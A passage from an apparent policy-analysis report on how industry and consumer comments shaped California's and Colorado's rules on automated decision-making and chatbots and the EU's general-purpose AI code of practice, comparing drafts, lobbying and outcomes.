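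But the timing was worse for consumer groups. In February, the Electronic Privacy Information Center had praised the original draft as strong, according to a footnote in *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2025). Industry groups disliked it and sent specific objections and edits. Consumer groups could comment on the narrower text only after May, when the agency had already made its main choices. A group that likes a draft may therefore do better to defend its most vulnerable clauses with evidence in the first round than to save detailed arguments for a revision.

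### What moved the board

The board faced pressure from elected officials as well as from commenters. CalChamber (2025) complained in July that the agency had ignored suggestions made that spring by Governor Gavin Newsom and about two dozen legislators. That complaint seems exaggerated, given how much the board had cut by then. Newsom's letter is dated late April, after the board had told staff to narrow the rules, so it can't have caused that decision. It may have discouraged the board from reversing course, and the governor's office could have expressed its views privately before then. In its replies to the second round of comments, the agency repeatedly promised to work with Newsom and the legislature on future policy.

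The board was also divided. Mactaggart had led the campaign for Proposition 24, which created the agency, but became the draft's main critic on the board. In April Mactaggart warned that the agency would "be sued repeatedly and by many parties" if it passed the rules, as quoted in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Stall on Automated Decision-Making Technology Rules from the California Privacy Protection Agency* (2025). Mactaggart proposed that staff report on six legal objections from the comments, and described the comments as "very explicit blueprints" for a constitutional challenge. The board didn't vote on the proposal because a public report might have exposed confidential legal advice, but staff agreed to look into the First Amendment objections.

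The comments and the board's disagreements are hard to treat as competing explanations. Mactaggart had already voted against opening the formal rulemaking and would probably have opposed the draft without the comments. But they gave him detailed legal arguments and showed the other members that well-funded organisations were prepared to make those arguments in court.

The limits of the statute probably mattered too. One legal argument in the comments the CPPA published was that "automated decisionmaking" is a term from European privacy law that does not cover decisions made by people, so the agency had no power over software that merely informs a human decision. In the second round, the agency rejected the related claim that it could regulate only fully automated decisions. But by then it had adopted a definition that leaves out decisions with real human involvement, so it no longer needed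 to win most of this argument. The federal health-software office had similarly narrowed its 2024 rule while insisting on its authority.

The order of events helps somewhat in weighing these explanations. After reading the first-round comments, staff prepared a new draft with only "relatively minor substantive changes", according to Privacy World's *The Future for California's Latest Generation of Privacy Regulations Is Uncertain* (2025). They set out the larger cuts separately, as options for the board. The comments seem to have supplied most of these options and much of the wording. Fear of lawsuits then probably did more than the comments' other arguments to make the board choose the narrower options, and political pressure probably made it easier to keep them. If so, the industry comments influenced the rules, but they might have achieved much less if the board had been more willing to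 go to court.

### Workable rules or lost protections

Most industry groups welcomed the changes and asked for more. The Business Software Alliance said the new definition created "a more workable threshold", but argued that software that assigns calls to call-centre workers should not face the same requirements as software that rejects job applicants. In a letter published by the CPPA (2025), the Entertainment Software Association praised "significant improvements" and asked for further changes to the audits and risk assessments. CalChamber was more critical, and said the final rules were "primed to cause significant harm" to the state's economy.

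The consumer and labour groups thought the agency had given up too much. In EPIC's *Coalition Comment to the CPPA on Rulemaking on Risk Assessment*, a coalition wrote that it was "deeply disappointed at the substantial weakening" of the draft. Consumer Watchdog feared that companies would escape the rules by having people monitor the software "in name only". Rideshare drivers told the board that automated systems had cut off their accounts arbitrarily and judged their work in ways they couldn't see. The revised text had removed one protection that mattered to them. Software that allocates work is now covered only if the workers are employees, though decisions about contractors' pay are still covered.

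Both descriptions are largely accurate. The rules are easier to follow because they cover fewer tools and require less, which also leaves people with fewer rights. Even so, Francis and Gluck consider them among the most significant rules yet made under the act (*CCPA Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, and Cybersecurity Audits*, 2025).

How much protection remains depends largely on what counts as human involvement. Some commenters pointed out that people tend to over-rely on automated recommendations, and that businesses had used minimal human involvement to avoid New York City's law on hiring software. They asked the agency to require that reviewers have "sufficient authority, resources, and time". The agency refused, saying that the duty to analyse the software's output already includes spending the necessary time on it. That reading is sensible, but it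 appears in the agency's reply, not in the rule. An employer that gives its staff twenty seconds per applicant could still claim that they reviewed each score. Employers are the first to judge whether their own review is sufficient, and in July 2025 the agency had 43 permanent staff for all of its work.

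## Colorado's rules on automated decisions and chatbots, 2026

Colorado is writing rules for much the same kind of software as California and, as of early December 2026, does not appear to have adopted a final text. Readers can therefore follow the requests and drafts in order before the outcome is known.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024, a broad law against discrimination by AI systems, never took effect. In May 2026 the state replaced it with the narrower Automated Decision-Making Technology Act, which drops duties such as impact assessments and focuses on telling people about decisions that went against them, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* (2026).

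The new Act applies when a company uses automated decision-making technology (ADMT) to "materially influence" an important decision about someone, such as whether they get a job, a home or a loan. If the result is bad for that person, the company must explain the software's role and let them see and correct the data the software used. It must also offer human review where commercially reasonable. In the same month, the legislature passed the Chatbot Safety Act, which protects people who use conversational AI, especially minors.

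### The timetable

The Colorado Department of Law, headed by Attorney General Phil Weiser, is writing one set of rules for both Acts. The ADMT Act requires it to finish certain rules before 1 January 2027. The Chatbot Safety Act doesn't require any, but Weiser thought rules would make companies' duties clearer, according to the Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*.

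| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| 15 June to 13 July 2026 | Informal comments, before any draft |
| 11 August | Draft rules published, formal comments open |
| 4 September | Last day for comments to affect the revised draft |
| 6 October | Interim draft |
| 26 October | Public hearing, and the deadline for written comments |
| Before 1 January 2027 | Final rules due |

The Colorado Department of Law began with questions instead of a draft. Its *Pre-Rulemaking Considerations for the Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) invited informal input from anyone on any aspect of the two Acts. Colorado publishes these comments, so outsiders can see at least the written part of the early lobbying that usually doesn't appear in federal dockets.

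The department had promised a revised draft by 23 September. The interim draft is dated 6 October, which left commenters 20 days to study it before the hearing.

The law firm Davis Polk says the Act will take effect on 1 January only if the attorney general finishes the required rules by then. The attorney general's website gives the same date without that condition. If the firm is right, a slow rulemaking would benefit companies that want more time, and the attorney general has a strong reason to avoid changes that would require another round of comments.

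xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the 2024 Act in April 2026. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on 8 October that enforcement was suspended. The legislature replaced the Act a month after xAI sued, so the company may need different arguments against the new law. It is unclear whether the suspension will still matter in January.

### "Materially influence"

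Much of the argument over the ADMT rules concerns the Act's phrase "materially influence." If software doesn't materially influence a decision, the company doesn't have to give the person any of the explanations or reviews the Act otherwise requires.

The phrase "materially influence" came from a working group that Governor Jared Polis convened to address complaints about the 2024 Act. That Act covered AI that was a "substantial factor" in a decision, which meant only that the system assisted the decision and could alter it. Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* describes "materially influence" as a higher bar. Under the new Act, the software's output must be more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor, and it must affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

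In July, CCIA (2026), a trade association for technology companies, asked the department to raise the threshold again. It complained that the Act's threshold was much lower than the one in California, whose rules cover only software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. EPIC, the privacy group that had also commented in California, wrote jointly with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, a children's advocacy group, to support the Act's definition. They wanted the department to make clear that a company can't escape the Act by having a person "rubber stamp" the software's decisions.

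The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) reported in August that many early comments had asked for rules clarifying the phrase. It offered two standards and asked the public to choose between them.

| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When the output is too minor to count | Its impact was "trifling, trivial, or incidental" | It was not "a substantial factor" |
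| When other evidence mattered more | The output can still count | The output may not count if other evidence played a "significantly larger role" |
| How a company can show the output didn't count | The decision-maker recorded a judgement before seeing it, never saw it or decided against it, or a fixed cut-off settled the matter | The decision-maker reviewed substantial other information that supported the result, understood the subject and had authority to decide |

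Both standards presume that an output counts if it concerns the person, the decision-maker saw it or used it to screen information, and the decision was consistent with it. The company then has to produce evidence to the contrary.

Suppose a landlord's software gives an applicant a score of 35 out of 100. An employee sees the score, reads the applicant's references and payslips, and rejects the application. Under Standard 1, the landlord would have trouble avoiding the Act unless the employee had recorded a view before seeing the score. Under Standard 2, the landlord could avoid it if the employee understood the documents, found that they supported a refusal, and was free to decide otherwise. The low score may have influenced how the employee read the references, but Standard 2 doesn't require the landlord to rule that out.

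Standard 2 also brought back the phrase "substantial factor" from the 2024 Act, but used it to raise the threshold for coverage, which had been low under that Act. A researcher who tracked only the wording could easily mistake this for a return to the older, broader law.

In September, the US Chamber of Commerce, the largest US business federation, asked for Standard 2 (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comment on Colorado ADMT*), and the interim draft adopted it. In its next letter (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*), the Chamber welcomed the choice and noted that companies could now also rebut the presumption by pointing to a consistently applied cut-off. In August, that option had appeared only under Standard 1 and was one of its more useful parts for businesses.

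The department had said publicly that it was undecided, and then it chose what a major commenter had requested, which is better evidence of influence than most dockets provide. But the department may already have been leaning towards that option when it offered two, or other commenters may have changed its mind.

The Chamber still opposes the presumption, especially the part about decisions "consistent with the outcome". Crenshaw argues that this confuses correlation with causation, because accurate software and a competent reviewer will often agree, and the company will have to defend itself each time. The complaint is fair as far as paperwork goes, but the presumption only decides who has to produce the evidence. The landlord knows how its employee reached the decision, and the rejected applicant cannot find out. The Chamber would replace the trigger with factors such as the reviewer's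 authority and expertise, which would leave little of the presumption.

It also wants the department to confirm that software applying fixed rules set by people, such as an income threshold, isn't covered at all. The interim draft instead lets companies use a cut-off as a defence, which is a narrower concession.

### Requests that the department refused

Companies lost several arguments about what they must do once the Act applies. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules*, required them to name every source of personal data, including data brokers, courts, schools and employers. The Chamber asked that companies give only categories, such as "public records". It argued that names would reveal business relationships and that companies often don't know where a vendor's data came from.

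The October draft still required companies to name their data sources. The Chamber replied that the Act requires companies to disclose the "types, categories, and sources" of data, and that categories would be unnecessary if companies had to name every source. This isn't convincing, because someone with a false conviction on file needs to know both the category, such as "criminal history", and the source, such as a particular court, to get it corrected.

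In some respects the October draft was stricter than the August one. By the Chamber's account, it presumes that a company knows where its vendors got their data. If the company doesn't hold the data, it must tell the person within fifteen days who does. The August draft's rules on access and correction had no such deadline and no duty to list third parties. The Chamber thinks fifteen days is too short, and wants companies to have to name only the supplier they dealt with directly.

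The department also refused to let companies withhold scores. A person who asks for their data must receive any score or prediction the software made about them. The Chamber fears that people could use the scores to work out how a fraud-detection model operates. But the department did grant the Chamber a related request by confirming in the October draft that the right to correct data doesn't extend to scores and opinions. The applicant in the earlier example could see their score of 35 and correct a wrong salary figure used to produce it, but couldn't demand that the company change the score to 70.

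The August draft required human reviewers, whenever feasible, to be neither the original decision-maker nor that person's subordinate. It also banned them from using ADMT in the review. The Chamber objected that small firms lack spare staff and that insurers routinely use AI in reviews. In October, the Chamber still considered the review rule more prescriptive than the Act, which requires only a trained reviewer with authority to override the decision.

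### Enforcement promises instead of a later date

The rules would take effect on 1 January 2027, the same day as the Act. At the October hearing, business groups from technology, banking and other industries complained about the short time to prepare, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

The interim draft kept the date. In a covering letter quoted by the Chamber, the department said the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" and "exercise appropriate discretion" while companies adapted. In its September letter, the Chamber had requested either a grace period or a statement that the attorney general would show restraint at first. It got the statement, but by October it no longer thought that was enough.

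Crenshaw points out that such a statement doesn't bind anyone and doesn't define an "egregious" violation. Weiser's second term also ends in January 2027, so a successor will make most enforcement decisions. The Chamber now wants at least twelve months after the final rules appear, or staged deadlines. If the department has no power to grant a delay, the Chamber wants the promise of restraint written into the rules. It also wants an estimate of compliance costs. Colorado lets anyone request a cost-benefit analysis of proposed rules, but only within five days of their publication.

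A regulator can easily make this kind of promise because it requires no change to the rules. The department may also lack the power to postpone duties that the legislature has already set for January. A delay would free every company from the rules for a time, but under the promise a cautious company will probably still prepare for 1 January, because it can't be sure how the next attorney general will behave. A company more willing to take risks may do very little, so the promise mostly helps the companies that regulators have most reason to worry about.

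The start date is the same in the August and October drafts. A study that counted granted requests, as Libgober's did for the Federal Reserve, should probably still count this one as a partial success, since the Chamber had named it as an acceptable alternative.

The consumer groups, EPIC and its partners, had asked for the opposite. The Act already lets the attorney general give a company 60 days to fix a violation, if a fix is possible and the company didn't break the law knowingly or repeatedly. The groups wanted the department to state that a fix is rarely possible, because the job or apartment will have gone to someone else by then. They also asked for the 60-day option to expire, but the August draft included neither request.

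### Which side did better on automated decisions

The three groups lost most of their requests about the Act's reach. They wanted a longer list of covered decisions, including places in advanced school courses, the choice of workers for layoffs and drivers' risk scores for car insurance. They also wanted the person affected, rather than the company, to judge whether an outcome was adverse. The August draft used the Act's definition of a covered decision and left out both their test for adverse outcomes and the risk assessments they wanted.

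They did much better on explanations, where they had asked the department to be "as prescriptive as possible" about what companies must tell people after a bad decision. Under the August draft, a company couldn't just cite its "internal standards or policies". It would have to give the main reasons, identify any inferences it drew about the person, and disclose any score that mattered. Failing to explain how the software had influenced the decision would also break the rules. The Chamber calls this an "explainability mandate" that would in effect ban some systems.

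Industry therefore got more of what it asked for on when the Act applies, while consumer groups got more of what they asked for on what companies must disclose once it does. Industry's gains probably matter more, because a company that can show its software wasn't a substantial factor doesn't have to disclose anything under the Act. Consumer groups seem to worry about this too. In October EPIC called the ADMT rules a positive step, but its lawyer Kara Williams said at the hearing that many of the rules would let companies "continue to avoid responsibility".

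### Chatbots

The Chatbot Safety Act requires companies that offer chatbots to the public to estimate users' ages, protect minors from sexual content and emotional manipulation, and have a protocol for users at risk of suicide or self-harm. They must also report annually to the attorney general. In July, NetChoice (2026), a trade association of internet companies, asked for flexible standards, objective safety criteria and practical ways to estimate age.

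These requests conflict somewhat, since an objective test allows less flexibility. The August draft is mostly flexible. For example, to decide whether a company took "reasonable measures" against emotional dependence, the department would consider whether the company had tested its chatbot in realistic conversations with minors. The tests could check whether the chatbot urges children to keep secrets from their parents or uses guilt to keep them talking, but the draft doesn't set a maximum failure rate.

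Some of the protections for minors are firmer. The default settings must prevent a chatbot from remembering a minor's earlier conversations and the company from using the minor's data for training. A company can't rely only on users' stated ages, or treat an inconclusive age check as proof that someone is an adult. If a company claims that a safeguard isn't technically feasible, the department may ask whether the company could have chosen not to release the chatbot.

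The age rules also include much of what the consumer groups wanted. Companies may collect only the data they need for the age check, and can't make a government ID the only option. The draft allows cryptographic methods the groups had recommended, which prove a user's age group without revealing anything else. But it also allows a face scan matched to an ID, and it leaves out the process the groups had proposed for approving new, more private methods.

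In September, the Chamber asked the department for guidance on when an age check is "commercially reasonable" and on how the rules should keep up with new technology and changing industry practice. The request's wording closely matches questions the department had asked before the July comments, and the August draft already listed factors for judging an age check. Researchers who look for a commenter's wording in a later rule should therefore check whether the commenter got it from the agency.

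For the self-harm protocols, the August draft asks companies to explain how they detect a user at risk and what they do next. It suggests details to include, such as when a human takes over and when the company calls emergency services, but doesn't prescribe the answers.

The annual reporting requirements are much more demanding. The consumer groups wanted the reports to be as "quantitative and consistent as possible", because the public otherwise depends on figures that companies choose. Under the draft, companies must report the total number of conversations, how many users they referred to crisis services, and the share of referrals that involved a real risk. They must also report how often they mistook minors for adults and how often minors encountered sexual content. The department can demand the underlying records within 30 days.

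The accuracy figure doesn't count users at risk who received no referral. If a chatbot makes 1,000 referrals and 900 involve a real risk, the company reports 90% accuracy, even if it missed another 5,000 users at risk. The draft requires companies to describe how they find missed cases and to report the measures they use, but it lets them choose those measures. That makes it hard to compare companies on missed cases, the most important failure.

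The groups had also asked for the reports to be published, but the August draft doesn't provide for that. The draft appears to contain an error, since the first report is due on 1 July 2027 but has to cover all of 2027.

The Chamber asked for lighter reports from smaller companies. The draft sorts companies into five sizes by number of users but requires the same figures from all of them. Companies can, however, reuse a similar report written for another state and add whatever is missing.

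The August draft follows the consumer groups' requests more closely than industry's on age checks and annual reports, but it includes the flexible standards industry wanted for protecting minors. Neither side had asked for much change to the self-harm protocols themselves. The October revision and the final rules could still change these outcomes.

The groups had less success with the Act's twelve exemptions, which they called "a compliance team's dream". The August draft narrows several of them. For example, a chatbot for simple tasks such as billing questions loses its exemption if it can hold a conversation about suicide. The draft leaves the exemptions for research, health care and theme parks unchanged. The groups suggested removing the theme park exemption, but the legislature wrote it into the Act, and a state agency generally can't repeal part of a statute by rule.

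## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, 2024 to 2025

California's and Colorado's rules mostly concern software that makes decisions about people, while the European Union has also regulated the most capable AI models. Between November 2024 and July 2025, a group of experts wrote three drafts and a final text of the safety requirements, and the companies that build the models commented during the drafting. This is the closest case so far to a comment period on frontier AI safety.

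The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, its category for the most capable general models. Under Article 55, providers must test these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents "without undue delay" and keep the models secure. The Act gives little detail on how to meet these duties. The details are in a voluntary code of practice.

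### Why a voluntary code carries weight

A company that refuses to sign the code still has to obey the Act. It must convince the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, that its own methods work as well as the code's. This is costly because the company must evaluate and defend its alternative (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025, *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*). The Commission has promised signatories a "reduced administrative burden" and more legal certainty (Andrews, *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*).

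Signing the code doesn't guarantee that a company complies with the Act, but the AI Office can use the code as a benchmark for all companies, including those that haven't signed. A weaker clause therefore probably lowers the standard for non-signatories too. Nemitz and Oueslati add that the Commission could formally adopt the code and make it the official way to assess compliance, even for companies that never signed. Their prediction that US judges will punish companies that ignore the code is much more speculative.

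### How the experts drafted it

The AI Office appointed thirteen outside experts as chairs and vice-chairs, partly because they had no financial interest in the outcome. They ran four working groups, one on transparency and copyright for all general-purpose models and three on safety for the most capable ones. Matthias Samwald led the group on risk assessment, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led the group on technical safeguards, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, led the group on governance.

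| Stage | Published | Comments due | Submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation before any draft | | September 2024 | 427 |
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November | 354 |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 336 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March | |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | | |

Commenters had two weeks to respond to the first draft and less than three weeks to respond to the third. The second comment period was longer but ran over Christmas. The experts drafting the code still missed the AI Act's deadline of 2 May 2025 by more than two months.

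The drafting process had around 1,000 participants, including observers and representatives of EU governments, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Participants could send written comments and attend working-group meetings. The companies that build general-purpose models also had separate workshops with the chairs.

The chairs had no duty to answer comments, but the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) explains many of their changes and often notes whether "providers" or "other stakeholders" had asked for them. It doesn't name companies, but it gives more detail than the US health-technology office did when it credited "several commenters".

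The table compares six safety measures across the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024), the second draft, and the final safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

| Measure | First draft | Second draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks every signatory must assess | Six | Five | Four |
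| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient" independent testing | Only if the model may add risk or the company lacks expertise | The default, with two exceptions |
| Incident reports | Incidents and near misses, no fixed deadline | Near misses optional, no fixed deadline | Incidents within 2 to 15 days |
| Publication of frameworks and model reports | Both, with redactions | Both, but a system card can replace a report | Summaries, where necessary |
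| Security against theft | No fixed level | A named security level | A goal the company sets, above a minimum |
| Whistleblower protection | A short commitment | A detailed commitment | Examples of good practice |

### The list of risks

The first draft listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. In the second draft, the chairs shortened the list by including automated AI research in a risk called "loss of human oversight".

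Discrimination, by contrast, became an optional risk. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 investigation by two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, describes confidential papers that Google and Microsoft sent to EU governments. Both companies used identical wording to ask for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to be made optional. The chairs then moved it, in the third draft, to a list of other risks "for potential consideration".

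The companies had a reasonable legal argument. The AI Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A mediocre model can discriminate against job applicants, so this harm may not be specific to frontier models. But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights. In March 2025, members of the European Parliament complained that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing" the law they had agreed, according to the Italian news agency ANSA (2025).

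The final text restores part of what the third draft removed. Its fixed list of risks covers weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also draw up a wider list of possible risks, using examples that include discrimination, privacy and child sexual abuse material. A company therefore has to consider discrimination but may decide that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind, whereas it can't leave biological weapons off its list.

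### Outside evaluation before release

The first draft called for companies to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before releasing a model. Providers objected that there were few qualified evaluators, that outside testing might be unnecessary, and that it could turn into a system of official approval. Some wanted the testing to be voluntary, while other commenters wanted it to be mandatory and stricter.

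The chairs' compromise in the second draft favoured the providers. A company would not need outside evaluators for a given risk if it had the expertise to do the assessment itself and could show that its model added no risk beyond that of models already on the market. A large developer with a good safety team could probably have avoided outside testing for many risks.

The chairs later tightened the measure on outside assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, thought the third draft was "considerably diluted" overall, but welcomed changes that made it harder for providers to exempt themselves from these assessments. Industry bodies called the assessments "burdensome", according to the law firm Slaughter and May.

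The final text requires outside evaluation by default and no longer exempts companies that have their own expertise. The first exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. A model qualifies only if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause harm, it scores no higher on relevant benchmarks (apart from trivial increases), and the company knows of no other difference that would materially raise the risk. A new flagship model would usually not qualify because it would score higher on those benchmarks.

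The second exception applies when a company searches early, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and still can't appoint a qualified evaluator. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable. The company still makes that decision itself, so an outside evaluator who reports a problem can't block a release.

Evaluators must be financially independent of the company and should have adequate access to the model, including, where appropriate, a version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

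Providers gained more on the timing of their reports to the AI Office. The first draft required companies to send their safety reports before deciding to release a model. Providers feared that this implied a need for approval, and the chairs moved the deadline to the day of release. The final text allows up to 15 more business days if the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith and the company sends an interim report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. The public could therefore be using a model for three weeks before the AI Office receives the full test results.

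### Incidents and near misses

The final text is much more precise about incidents than either of the first two drafts, which had no numerical deadlines. A company must send an initial report within a set time after learning that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model
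- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law

The company must also report if it suspects "with reasonable likelihood" that its model was involved. It must then update the report at least every four weeks until it has dealt with the incident, and send a final report within 60 days after that. Companies must keep their records for at least five years, compared with 12 months in the second draft.

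The first draft of the code required companies to have a process for reporting near misses, but the second only encouraged it. The chairs said this was partly to correct an inconsistency, because one passage in the first draft mentioned near misses and another did not. The final text has no separate duty to report them. However, a company must include any relevant pattern of near misses when it reports an actual incident, and must update its safety report if a near miss undermines the case for keeping the model available. The AI Office may therefore learn about some near misses indirectly, but it won't have a full record.

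Commenters had asked for clarity about which incidents to report and how. The chairs didn't say who, if anyone, had asked them to drop near misses.

### What companies publish

The code requires companies to write a safety framework and a report on each model. The framework describes how a company decides whether its models are too dangerous and what it does about those that are. Under the first draft, companies would have published both, with redactions for trade secrets or details that could increase the risk.

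Providers said that publishing model reports was too burdensome and went beyond the AI Act. In response, the chairs let them instead publish a system card, a shorter document that describes a model's tests and safeguards. The chairs noted that providers typically released something similar already.

The final text requires companies to publish less. They must release summaries of their frameworks and reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and each company first judges what is necessary. The AI Office gets the full framework, and it gets the full model report apart from redactions that national security laws require. The Office can therefore still check a company's reasoning, but outside researchers may have much less to examine.

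The evidence of industry influence is clearer on publication than in the discrimination episode. In the discrimination episode, the chairs made a change that Google and Microsoft had asked for, but they could have had their own reasons. On publication, the chairs said they made their revision in response to providers' feedback. That explanation covers only the second draft, so it doesn't establish who obtained the further cuts in the final text.

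The second draft had also included numerical targets, which the chairs called key performance indicators. One was to publish updated frameworks within 15 working days of sending them to the AI Office, and another was to give outside researchers access to released models within 30 days of a request. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2025) dropped all the indicators, and the chairs said they had sharpened the reporting commitments instead. Some of the targets were crude, but an outsider could have checked whether companies met them.

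The schedule for reviewing companies' frameworks also changed back and forth. The first draft had companies review them every year, and the second every six months. The final text returns to a yearly review, with an earlier one if something goes seriously wrong.

### Theft and whistleblowers

Someone who steals a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can run the model without its safeguards. In the second draft, the chairs responded to requests for more concrete measures by choosing a security standard from RAND, a US research organisation. Companies would have had to stop well-resourced non-government attackers, including insiders. The chairs encouraged companies to aim for stronger security if they expected foreign governments to attack.

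The final text doesn't require the RAND level. Each company sets its own security goal, which must cover insiders and a team of about ten professional hackers who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack. This appears to be roughly the same attacker as before. The goal must also cover "other expected threat actors", which could include governments, but the company decides whether it expects them.

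Companies can replace the protections listed in the code with others that achieve the same aim. They also don't have to protect a model that is less capable than one anybody can already download. That exemption seems sensible, since a thief would gain little. The security measures became more flexible without becoming obviously weaker.

Whistleblower protection was weakened more. Various commenters had asked the chairs to restate the main duties in the EU's whistleblowing directive, and the second draft did so, covering confidential reporting channels, a reply within three months and a ban on retaliation. The final text includes telling staff about the company's whistleblower policy and not retaliating against them only as examples of a "healthy risk culture".

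The directive still protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, regardless of the code. The example about retaliation also covers anyone who gives the authorities well-founded information about systemic risks, even if the company hasn't broken the law. But it would have been stronger as a commitment than as an example.

### The charge of privileged access

Corporate Europe Observatory argues that US technology companies weakened the code because they had better access to the people writing it. The reported list for the provider workshops included fifteen US companies, nearly half the total. About 350 other organisations couldn't attend those workshops. In the working-group meetings, participants submitted questions in advance through an online tool and voted for the ones they wanted answered, but they couldn't unmute themselves or write comments.

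Google had complained to the Commission that other participants "heavily outweighed" model developers. Developers were outnumbered, but they didn't need to win votes on which questions to ask because they could discuss clauses directly with the drafters.

The Commission confirms that the provider workshops took place, and in December 2024 it promised to share the minutes with all participants. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said this didn't happen. If they are right, other groups couldn't rebut claims that the companies made in private, such as how long an evaluation takes or how much it costs. The sources are mostly anonymous and Corporate Europe Observatory is a campaign group, so the claim about the minutes is less certain than the existence of the workshops.

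Civil society groups got a workshop of their own only after the third draft. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, said the organisers told the groups that only minor changes were still possible. Small organisations struggled to keep up with the drafts because many had just one or two people following the process. Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that even some who praised the inclusive process thought its speed and technical difficulty kept people out.

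Another complaint was about the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. One of them, Wavestone, had worked with Microsoft to promote its AI assistant in French companies. Another, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had Google, Meta and Microsoft as paying members. According to insiders, the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters. Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reported that campaigners would take the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

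A consultant who summarises hundreds of submissions can influence which points the drafters notice. But nobody has pointed to a slanted summary, and a professor of public management whom the campaigners consulted said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest.

The most serious allegation came in June 2025, when Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that a few leading US companies had held bilateral meetings and seen the latest version of the text when others had not. Nemitz had recently retired from a senior post at the Commission and may have been well informed, but the article doesn't describe the evidence. If the claim is true, those companies could comment on wording that others had no chance to defend.

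### The reply

The chairs gave three main reasons. They thought measures should be proportionate, so a company releasing a model much like an existing one shouldn't have to repeat every test. They tried to stay within the AI Act, which a voluntary code can't change. They also doubted that some measures were feasible, especially outside evaluation in a field with few evaluators.

These arguments are all plausible, and the chairs didn't accept every industry claim about feasibility. The final text makes outside evaluation the default and addresses the shortage of evaluators with a narrow exception, which seems better than letting most companies test themselves.

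The Commission could also point to its plans, announced in *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), for extra workshops with civil society and with businesses that use the models. Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain, a European think tank, called the overall arrangement a compromise. He said that the Act hadn't required the Commission to include civil society at all, but that the Commission had also given providers direct access.

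Companies argued that the drafts went beyond the Act and would hold back innovation. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach". *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry comment in the German parliament's lobbying register, was more careful. It welcomed several improvements but warned that complex requirements would use up "finite risk management resources" without clear benefits. Engineers writing reports would have less time to test models, but outsiders can't easily tell how often this would happen because only the companies know how their safety teams spend their time.

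The companies could also threaten not to sign the code, which gave them leverage that commenters on a US rule lack. A code without the main developers' signatures would have embarrassed the Commission. One civil society participant told Corporate Europe Observatory that such a code would be "a joke", and expected the drafters to concede just enough to get the companies to sign. The threat was limited because a company that refused would still be subject to the Act.

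### Pressure from Washington

The US government supported the companies' case. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that EU regulation could "kill" AI. That month President Trump also threatened tariffs on governments that taxed or fined US technology companies. In April, the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission opposing the code, as Euronews (2025) reported. The mission called the code too burdensome and pushed for a pause in implementing the AI Act, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's summary of press reports.

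The letter didn't secure a pause on this part of the Act, since the duties for general-purpose models took effect on schedule on 2 August 2025. It arrived after the third draft, so it can't have caused the removal of the numerical targets or the changes in how the drafts treated discrimination. It could have influenced the final revision, but so could the companies' comments, which raised many of the same objections. Research on foreign participation elsewhere gives some reason to take such pressure seriously, but the drafts alone aren't enough to separate Washington's influence from the companies'.

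### Who signed

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents EU governments, approved the code in August 2025. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the signatories, according to EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice*. OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral AI had also committed to sign by 30 July, according to the web page *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*.

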